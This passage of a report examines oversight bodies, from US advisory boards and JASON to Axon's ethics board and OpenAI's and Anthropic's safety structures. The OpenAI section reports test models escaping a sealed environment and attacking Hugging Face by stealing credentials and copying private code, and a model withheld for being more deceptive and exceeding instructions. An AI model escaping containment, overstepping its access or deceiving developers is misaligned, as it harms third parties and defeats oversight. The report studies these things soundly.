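An executive order had created the board, so the department could dismiss all its members without asking Congress. The board had drawn reasonable criticism, partly because some members worked for security companies that competed with firms it might examine, and they had to stand aside from some cases. If the department wanted to fix this, it could have let the members finish their work first or handed their evidence to a successor.

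JASON, a group of scientists that has studied bombing in Vietnam and the ageing of plutonium, has twice lost a Pentagon sponsor and survived. Around the start of 2002, the Pentagon's research agency wanted JASON to admit members the agency had chosen. JASON refused, the agency stopped its funding, and a more senior Pentagon research office took over the contract within months. That office ended the contract in March 2019. The Pentagon said it now needed only one study.

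This time the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, a regular customer outside the Pentagon, offered JASON a temporary contract so that the summer's studies could go ahead. Congress then directed another Pentagon office, in the defence act for 2020, to seek a continuing arrangement with the group. JASON had no legal protection in either dispute, but it had several customers with their own budgets, so no single office could close it by declining to pay.

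### Oppenheimer's clearance

An organisation can also remove an adviser by taking away his access. J. Robert Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee when his term ended in 1952, but remained a consultant with a security clearance. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance. Its chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, who had disagreed with Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb. The charges dealt mainly with Oppenheimer's past links to communists, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

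A three-member hearing board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have stopped consulting him without a hearing. The formal finding did much more damage than letting the contract expire would have done, because it cut him off from secret work across the government and showed other scientists what might happen to them if they dissented. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations and said it was not punishing him for his opinions. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

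A fixed term does not protect a panel member who loses their security clearance, because members need one to do their work. The organisation they examine, or one closely connected to it, usually decides who gets a clearance. It would be safer to let a different body hear an appeal before a serving member loses access.

### Do leaders need advisers they trust?

The events at the Pentagon from late 2020 are the strongest argument for letting leaders dismiss advisers. After Trump lost the election, his administration removed Henry Kissinger, Madeleine Albright and others from the Defense Policy Board, and put two of his former campaign officials, Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, on the board that advises on the department's management. When Lloyd Austin became defence secretary two months later, he dismissed hundreds of members across dozens of panels and ordered a review of which panels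 the department needed. If Austin had been unable to remove those members, he would have had to take advice from people his predecessors had appointed just before leaving office.

In 2025, under Pete Hegseth, the department again dismissed the members of its panels. It also closed some panels permanently, including the committee on women in the services, which a spokesperson accused of pursuing a divisive feminist agenda. The Pentagon later merged the Defense Innovation Board, which had written the AI principles, with the older Defense Science Board. Administrations of both parties have now treated a new secretary as free to dismiss panel members on taking office.

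A panel can also outlive its use. Staff go on arranging meetings, members enjoy the title, and no official gains much by closing it. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 deals with this quite well by ending most advisory committees after two years unless someone renews them or Congress has provided otherwise. A new government may simply want different expertise, which is roughly the reason the new British government gave for replacing its military AI ethics panel.

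These arguments are convincing for an advisory panel that exists to help a particular minister. If she doesn't trust its members, she won't listen to them, and protecting their seats achieves nothing. The arguments are much weaker for a body that reports to a legislature or the public about what the minister is doing, because such a body is useful when she would rather not hear from it. The Supreme Court's reasoning in the Slaughter case complicates this, because it treats the president's control over executive officials as a matter of democratic accountability. But that is a reason to put an oversight body outside the executive, and doesn't show that the executive can oversee itself.

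### Which protections held

| Protection | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | LeBlanc's term on the privacy board, which runs to 2028 | Has not held so far |
| Seats for both parties, with one person able to dismiss | The privacy board, 2025 | Failed |
| A statute requiring cause for dismissal | The Federal Trade Commission, 2025–2026 | Failed |
| Several independent sources of money | JASON, 2002 and 2019 | Held |
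| A legislature that controls removal | Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, 2020 | Held |

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception to the failures. The Supreme Court left it out of the Slaughter ruling, according to the headline of Viviani (2026), *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies*. A separate decision has protected Lisa Cook, one of its governors, for now (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). Few oversight bodies are likely to get the same treatment, because dismissing their members doesn't alarm financial markets.

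The British case is more encouraging. The prime minister nominates members of the Intelligence and Security Committee after consulting the leader of the opposition, but Parliament appoints them, and the members elect their own chair. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the new committee. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, stood against him and won with the votes of the four opposition members. Johnson expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party the same day, but could not remove him from the committee without a vote of the House of Commons, which he did not seek. The committee published its delayed report on Russia six days later.

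Johnson had a majority of 80 and might have won such a vote, but he would have had to hold it in public, days before the release of a report he had already delayed, and some of his own MPs would probably have rebelled. Britain's judicial commissioners have a similar protection. The prime minister appoints them on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence, both houses of Parliament must vote to remove one, which no government has tried to make them do.

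GAO, Congress's audit agency, is one body of this kind. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for its head, the president nominates one and the Senate confirms the nominee. The head serves for 15 years, and a president acting alone cannot dismiss him. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked to place staff at GAO. GAO refused because it belongs to Congress, and the team did not place any staff there.

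A panel can stop working because its seats are empty, even if its members are protected from dismissal. The British committee did not exist for seven months after the 2019 election, and the privacy board lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, although nobody had been sacked. A rule that members stay until their successors arrive would prevent most of these gaps. The privacy board's law has a version of that rule, but with a one-year limit, which has since run out for Felten. Without the limit, a president who disliked a member whose term had ended would have to nominate a replacement, and the board would keep its quorum while the Senate considered the nominee.

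## Corporate ethics boards and the threat of resignation

No law requires a company to keep an ethics board. The company writes the board's rules, picks its first members and can close it at any time, so the board lacks the legal protection that Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee had against Boris Johnson. Its members can still resign publicly. In June 2022 nine members of the AI Ethics Board at Axon, an American police supplier, resigned over a plan to put armed drones in schools, and Axon paused the plan as the news got out.

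### The board's early record

Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that disables people with an electric shock, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. Its customers included about 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 US law enforcement agencies, according to Dastin and Dave's *Axon halts Taser drone work as most of its ethics panel said* (2022).

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on AI and other policing technology, but not to approve products. The company promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the other terms. Axon chose the first members, who suggested others. Each member could receive $15,000 a year, from a $5,000 fee and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Members sent written questions to Axon's engineers, and the board wrote that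 the company had always given it the information it asked for.

The members signed non-disclosure agreements covering products in development. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that Axon never brought to production. If the board persuaded Axon to drop a product early on, the public might therefore never hear about it.

About 40 civil rights groups wrote to Axon's ethics board as it started work, asking it to rule out real-time facial recognition on body cameras. Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice movements to join the board, but most declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements.

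In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop products that match faces to a database, because the technology was too unreliable and less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed not to sell face matching on body cameras "at this time", as Complex reported. This is probably the board's best-known success. Axon had already told the members that none of its staff were working on such a product, so the board obtained a useful public promise but did not stop a project. Body-camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift anyway.

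The board's next report, *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), covered cameras that read licence plates and alert police to wanted vehicles. It made 15 recommendations without endorsing Axon's decision to enter that market. For example, it recommended that police check a plate by eye before stopping a car, and that Axon let them switch off immigration alerts. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* says Axon agreed to adopt nearly all the board's ethical recommendations for its new in-car camera. This account is not fully independent, because the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. Axon had also suggested some of the safeguards itself.

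The evidence for a smaller change is better. Axon had built a feature that let the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. The board worried about privacy, faked videos and excessive policing, and Axon disconnected the feature from its service for collecting evidence from the public. In this case the feature already existed, and the Policing Project attributes the change directly to the board's concerns.

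### A vote against a small trial

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it was planning a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. A Taser works only within about 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer, which might save the person's life. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) gives the former board members' account of what followed.

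The board considered only this use, and only as a trial. It spent a year designing safeguards:

- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was within the rules.
- Local legislators would have to authorise the trial.
- Officers would have to be at the scene, normally with the drone and the suspect in sight.
- An investigation would follow each use and end in a public report.
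- Axon would disable the drones of any police force that misused them.

The board then voted on whether Axon should run the trial with every safeguard in place. Four members voted yes because American police were shooting and killing over a thousand people a year. Eight voted no because they thought the safeguards depended on police forces enforcing their own rules, which many did badly. They also thought a successful trial would lead to sales to less careful forces, and that rivals might sell armed drones with fewer controls.

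Research on ordinary Tasers did not clearly support either side. An Axon-funded review found only three studies that measured how Tasers changed the use of force. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers and gun use did not fall, although use of force declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but those officers might already have been more aggressive. The third study used a training exercise in which nobody was in danger.

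### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited outside the classroom for more than an hour. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would sit in school ceilings, and a remote pilot would fly them using cameras around the building.

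The board had never assessed this use. Axon told the members about it only that week, and they begged the company to hold off. They doubted that a drone could get through closed doors or that a Taser would work on a gunman in body armour. They had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Smith argued that he had to act while people were still horrified by the Uvalde shooting. "If I wait another six months, the world is going to change," he said, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, which carries two Associated Press reports.

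Axon publicised the board's unanimous statement calling the company's decision "deeply regrettable". Smith used the dissent to defend the company, telling the Associated Press that it showed "our board is not a whitewash". A company can therefore gain some credibility from advisers who disagree with it in public, as long as they do not resign.

Accounts differ on whether the pause or the resignations came first. The Associated Press reported that Axon halted the project on Monday 6 June, after the resignations. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates the pause to Sunday and the resignation statement to Monday. According to Dastin and Dave's report for Reuters, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told the agency on Sunday that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Axon announced the pause later that day, and in his statement Smith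 regretted that some members had "chosen to withdraw". The nine published their letter, the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), on Monday. So Axon paused the project after it knew about the resignations but before the letter came out.

The board most likely had 12 members. The Policing Project's press release that Monday, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives 13, as does Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). But the former members' later report gives 12, which matches the 8–4 vote. If there were 12, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the trial. Board members who disagreed about armed drones could still agree that Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

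The resignations probably persuaded Smith to give way, though they were not the only pressure on Axon. EFF had urged people to put hard questions to him in an online discussion that Friday, and many did. But he was still defending the plan that day, when one member was already predicting resignations to reporters. He gave way on Sunday, after nine people had decided to leave.

### What became of the drones

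Axon gave up very little by pausing, because it had no drone to sell and expected only a working prototype the following year. By September 2022 Smith was trying to win over teachers and policymakers. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and small ground vehicles. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* describes Sky-Hero as a military drone maker and reports that some of its machines could already distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle.

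Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had none for sale, and that interest was highest in public safety work. It estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis. Axon has since expanded into a different drone business, buying Dedrone, which protects sites against other people's drones, in 2024. Dedrone's quarterly revenue passed $100 million in 2026, according to Critical Communications Review (2026).

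The ethics board disbanded soon after the resignations. That September Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders and led by an Axon executive. It advises on a limited number of products each year. A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports were no longer on the site either. According to Biometric Update, Axon had promised in 2018 to publish one or two reports a year on the old board's work. By May 2025 Axon (2025) was describing an internal system of AI governance led by privacy and ethics experts.

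### How resignation works as a power

A company that recruits respected outsiders usually wants some of their credibility, which is an example of what Boswell calls the legitimising use of experts. Members who resign publicly take that credibility away and create a news story. A company that has advertised its board widely loses the most, so the publicity gives members some leverage even if it also makes the panel look decorative.

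Board members can threaten to resign more than once, but they lose that leverage when they leave. Axon had rejected the board's advice before and nobody had left, so Smith may reasonably have thought the members would stay this time too. After the nine left, they could no longer object as board members when Axon returned to the idea, and they no longer saw its plans early. Without the board, they would probably not have heard about the drone in 2021, when it was much easier to influence.

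Resignations also work better when members leave together. The technical member of the Dutch review board resigned alone in 2022 over plans to weaken its prior checks, and the law still took effect two years later. A group needs a reason that all its members accept, which is hard to find when they disagree about the product. Axon's written promise to consult its board gave the nine who resigned such a reason. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, accepted that "sometimes the company takes our advice and sometimes it doesn't," but he objected to Axon dropping the discussion altogether.

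The members also had to be free to say why they resigned. Their non-disclosure agreements let them discuss only what Axon had already made public about the drone. Axon had agreed to a public report on the board's decision, but if it had cancelled the report and kept developing the drone in secret, the nine could have resigned but not said why. They could give their reasons in June 2022 largely because Smith had announced the plan himself.

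I think leaving was the better choice for Axon's board members, since they had already objected privately and publicly without effect. Members who stay after a company breaks its main promise to them also weaken that promise for their successors. Some members might still reasonably have stayed, because a board that loses its strongest critics may give weaker advice on the next product, and the company can choose more agreeable replacements.

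### Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. When Google announced it on 26 March 2019, it had eight outside members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, the diplomat who later ran the CIA. They were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The council had no right to demand information and no say over products.

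More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council, mainly because she opposed transgender rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, saying the council could not work as intended in the current environment. The pressure came mostly from employees, and Google needed them far more than its advisers. A year earlier, staff protests had led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

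DeepMind, a British AI lab owned by Google, gave its outside reviewers much greater resources. In 2016 journalists revealed that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, was sharing the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, which was building an app to warn doctors of kidney injury. That July DeepMind appointed nine unpaid reviewers to examine its health division. They met about four times a year and had a budget to commission work from outside experts, including a security test. They published annual reports in 2017 and 2018.

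The reviewers of DeepMind's health division criticised its original agreement with the Royal Free hospital as unclear, but it was Britain's data protection regulator that ruled, in July 2017, that the hospital had broken the law. In their second report, the reviewers asked how the division would make money and how far it could resist instructions from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google. It closed the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British operation was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers had identified the right risk but had no power over the reorganisation, which removed the division they were reviewing.

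| | Axon | Google | DeepMind Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on AI and policing products | Discuss difficult uses of AI | Examine the health division's work |
| Access | Briefings and answers from engineers, under non-disclosure agreements | None before it closed | Staff and information, with a budget for outside experts |
| Publication | Reports, but no discussion of unreleased products | A planned summary | Annual reports |
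| What changed | A promise on facial recognition, limits on two products and a pause on drones | Nothing | More public scrutiny, but no product known to have been dropped |
| How it ended | Nine members resigned | Google closed it after staff protests | DeepMind closed it when the team moved to Google |

### Is it ethics washing?

Critics call such boards "ethics washing", meaning that companies use talk of ethics to look responsible and delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge about a European Union expert group on which he sat, days after Google closed its council. He had helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group's final guidelines dropped the term. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up boards to address the harms of their own products was "a very problematic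 concept".

The members reply that they made a difference while better rules were missing. In their resignation letter, the nine listed the facial recognition promise and the withdrawal of the social media tool among their results. That withdrawal alone is enough to refute the claim that the board was only for show. A board that existed purely to reassure the public would also have been unlikely to vote against its sponsor's project and then publish 30 pages explaining why.

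But the board had the most success with projects that Axon could easily give up. Axon was not building face matching, and the social media tool was one feature among many. The company had been exploring the drone idea since at least 2016, however, and Smith had promoted it in a book and a graphic novel. Theresa May had little to lose by refusing the water cannon, but Smith was deciding on his own idea. A board that can only advise is likely to have the least influence over the projects that matter most to the chief executive, which may well be the riskiest.

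The promise on facial recognition also lasted only a few years longer than the board. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The Daily Herald reported that Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. The technology may have improved since 2019, and Smith had promised only to hold off "at this time". But the old board had wanted evidence of benefits and an open public process before any police force adopted it. Friedman, by then speaking only for himself, objected that there had been too little public debate and outside testing.

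Ryan Calo, another of the nine, had told The Markup in 2023 that "law needs to be a backstop" for corporate ethics. Edmonton formally had a legal backstop in Alberta's privacy commissioner, whose office did not depend on Axon for its existence. According to Biometric Update, she objected that the police had failed to get approval for the trial.

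## Safety committees and trusts inside frontier AI companies

Axon's ethics board could object to the armed drone and resign over it, but its vote could not stop the project. OpenAI and Anthropic have written stronger oversight powers into their corporate structures. At OpenAI, a four-person committee can halt the release of a model, which on paper makes it an approval body. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. The trust is harder to classify because it chooses people and has no vote on products.

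### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. In late 2025 the other three members also sat on OpenAI's board, among them Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, according to UNB. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Kolter said its concerns went well beyond catastrophic risks, and Fortune (2025) gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

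The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and let it go ahead on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the ones that matter most for releases:

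- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
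- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because OpenAI writes the thresholds. The duty to notify the attorney general makes the committee harder to dissolve quietly than Axon's board was. But the attorney general has no veto and would have to go to court to enforce the agreement.

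The agreement also protects the committee's authority better than it protects the members. It named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but nothing in it stops the nonprofit's board from replacing him or the other members. Everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly everyone who could remove a stubborn member was also responsible for the company.

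Both states tried to reduce this overlap. Delaware's version of the condition was that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The deadline was late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named the second director by early September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

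### Two formal delays

In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times its requests for more information had ended up causing a delay. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee affects when models come out, because he gave it under oath and it could be checked against the company's own records. But he had an interest in showing that the committee worked, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything in the meantime. A delay would show very little influence unless OpenAI used the time to improve the model's safeguards.

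The informal delays could matter more than the formal ones, as informal pressure did at the US surveillance court, where judges' questions led to changes in about a quarter of submissions in one summer. OpenAI's lack of pushback is harder to interpret. The company may respect the committee, or the committee may so far have asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

The contract that creates the approval right is not public either, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. The committee may be able to get help through the California agreement, which obliges the company to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable,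 the nonprofit's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", so he seems unlikely to demand a large oversight staff.

### Harm before a release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. Around 700 AI agents took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

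The committee's best-known power, over releases, would not have helped because nothing was being released. Its mandate does cover model development, and its approval right might extend to dangerous tests. But the committee can't refuse something that nobody brings to it, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told its members about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation, which is an oversight body's job but comes too late to prevent the harm.

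### The Safety Advisory Group

Most decisions about a model start well below the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different departments judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

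The group is therefore an advisory panel of insiders. Its members know far more about the models than any outsider, but they advise their own bosses, who presumably also appoint them.

The thresholds affected at least one model in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The company paused some training and testing. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Shortly before the release, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers would initially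 get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI had a written rule in place before the test result, and it slowed down when the result came in. However, 17 days before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and that alone might have made any company cautious. The framework was also unfinished, because it specified when to slow down but not what would be safe enough to start again. OpenAI had meant to add safeguards for Critical models before it built one, but had to work them out while Astra was delayed.

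OpenAI went further in late September, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came just before the company's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

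Withholding a nearly finished product at that moment was a much bigger sacrifice than Axon's pause on a drone it had not built. But Jackson attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company, and no public account credits the committee or the advisory group. The announcement would have been the same whether the committee insisted, staff acted first because they expected the committee to refuse, or Altman decided without either body.

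OpenAI made two other changes in 2026 that affect how much the advisory group can do. It split up the preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. In July it also moved its safety work back into its research division. The advisory group depends on the people who run the tests, so it is reasonable to worry that these changes will weaken it, although bad test results still counted against GPT-6.1 two months later.

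In May, OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and lists the advisory group's responsibilities among the omissions. California can penalise a company for breaking the rules it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework has weaker legal backing. OpenAI (2026) had already said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. That is compatible with the criticism, because a company can drop such practices without breaking the law.

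### The well-being council and erotica

On 14 October 2025, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced eight outside experts on mental health and technology who would advise OpenAI, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Within hours, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder quotes him as writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world," and reports that he had not warned his staff.

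The council unanimously opposed adult mode. Its members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly gain access. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued developing the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. At one point, the company's age checks were misclassifying about 12% of underage users as adults.

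Both the plan and the advice are unusually clear in this case, because Altman made the plan public before the council could comment on it, and all eight members opposed it. OpenAI intended to launch with text only, leaving out erotic images, voice and video, but that restriction can't safely be attributed to the council, because employees had also raised concerns and OpenAI was struggling to block scenarios involving children or a lack of consent.

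The council did not stop work on the feature. Advisers can't expect to win every argument, and a company may reasonably think that adults should decide for themselves, but the timing is harder to defend. OpenAI had been consulting many of the same experts informally since earlier that year, so it could have asked them about erotica before Altman's post. By announcing the council and the feature on the same day, OpenAI got credit for having advisers before they had discussed the feature as a council, which comes close to legitimation. The public then learned of the members' unanimous warning from a newspaper.

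### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic described its unusual structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The share generally carries no vote on other matters put to shareholders.

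Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, and the prospectus describes them as "financially disinterested". The rule presumably exists because a trustee with a large shareholding could lose a lot of money by backing directors who held back a profitable model.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office at the time, when a fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also belongs to JASON, the group that studied the bombing of North Vietnam. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance experience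 may be enough for choosing directors, but trustees without AI safety expertise would depend on others to interpret a model's test results.

The seven founders jointly own a company that holds another single share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. These include the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

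However, Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the exact terms are in a trust agreement that Anthropic has not published. The company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood just before the filing, contained no way to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in that agreement.

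Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock, Class E, that votes only on certain matters, and overruling the trust may be one of them. If he is right, the founders can't weaken the trust by themselves, and employees who value it could protect it. But many employees also own ordinary shares, so they would have a financial interest in the outcome.

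### What electing directors can do about one release

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model next week and the trustees think it is dangerous. The trustees have no vote on the release, but they can speak to the directors they elected and replace any who won't act. Those directors can order the chief executive to wait or, as a last resort, dismiss him. This could work in principle, but the trustees would have a week to learn of the problem, agree on it and perhaps find new directors.

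Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to go ahead. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before proceeding.

The trust can also lose its majority if it leaves a seat empty. In early October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four. According to loops, it had filled only three. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and an investors' representative. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive would have broken the tie. The American privacy board also lost its power through empty seats, but the US president controlled its nominations, whereas Anthropic's trust could have restored its majority by appointing a fourth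 director.

The trust is better suited to larger, slower questions. A board majority can change the chief executive, the budget or the whole safety policy. OpenAI's committee cannot do any of these by holding up one model. But Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, while OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' finances on safety questions. An Anthropic director who voted for a risky release partly because the company needed the revenue could therefore be acting within the rules.

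There is no documented case of the trust delaying a release or removing a director because of one. The public record is consistent with two explanations, which are that directors may behave more carefully because the trust can remove them, or that the trustees may never have disagreed with the company about a model.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's well-being council | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
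|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Oversee safety and security in developing and releasing models | Judge severe risks and recommend safeguards | Advise on healthy use of AI | Elect and remove most directors |
| Access | The chair can attend company board meetings and see directors' information | Members work at OpenAI | Members can pose questions | Unpublished trust agreement; notice of some release decisions under the 2024 policy |
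| Publication | No right in the California agreement | No known right | No known right | No known right |
| Power to refuse | Can halt a release | None, since leadership can reject its advice | None | None over a release |
| Who can remove members | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Presumably OpenAI's management | Presumably OpenAI | Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors |
| Recorded use | Two formal delays, and others through questions | No decision publicly credited to it | A unanimous warning, after which work continued | Three directors in office in October 2026 |

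### The other developers

Under the safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025, decisions about model risks stayed inside the company. Google DeepMind named internal councils, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence, that could review and approve its plan for a model approaching a dangerous capability. Microsoft left the final decision on high-risk models to its executive officers or people they appointed, and Meta left it to senior managers. Meta also has an Oversight Board of outsiders whose rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company, but it doesn't decide on AI models. xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks.

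| | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
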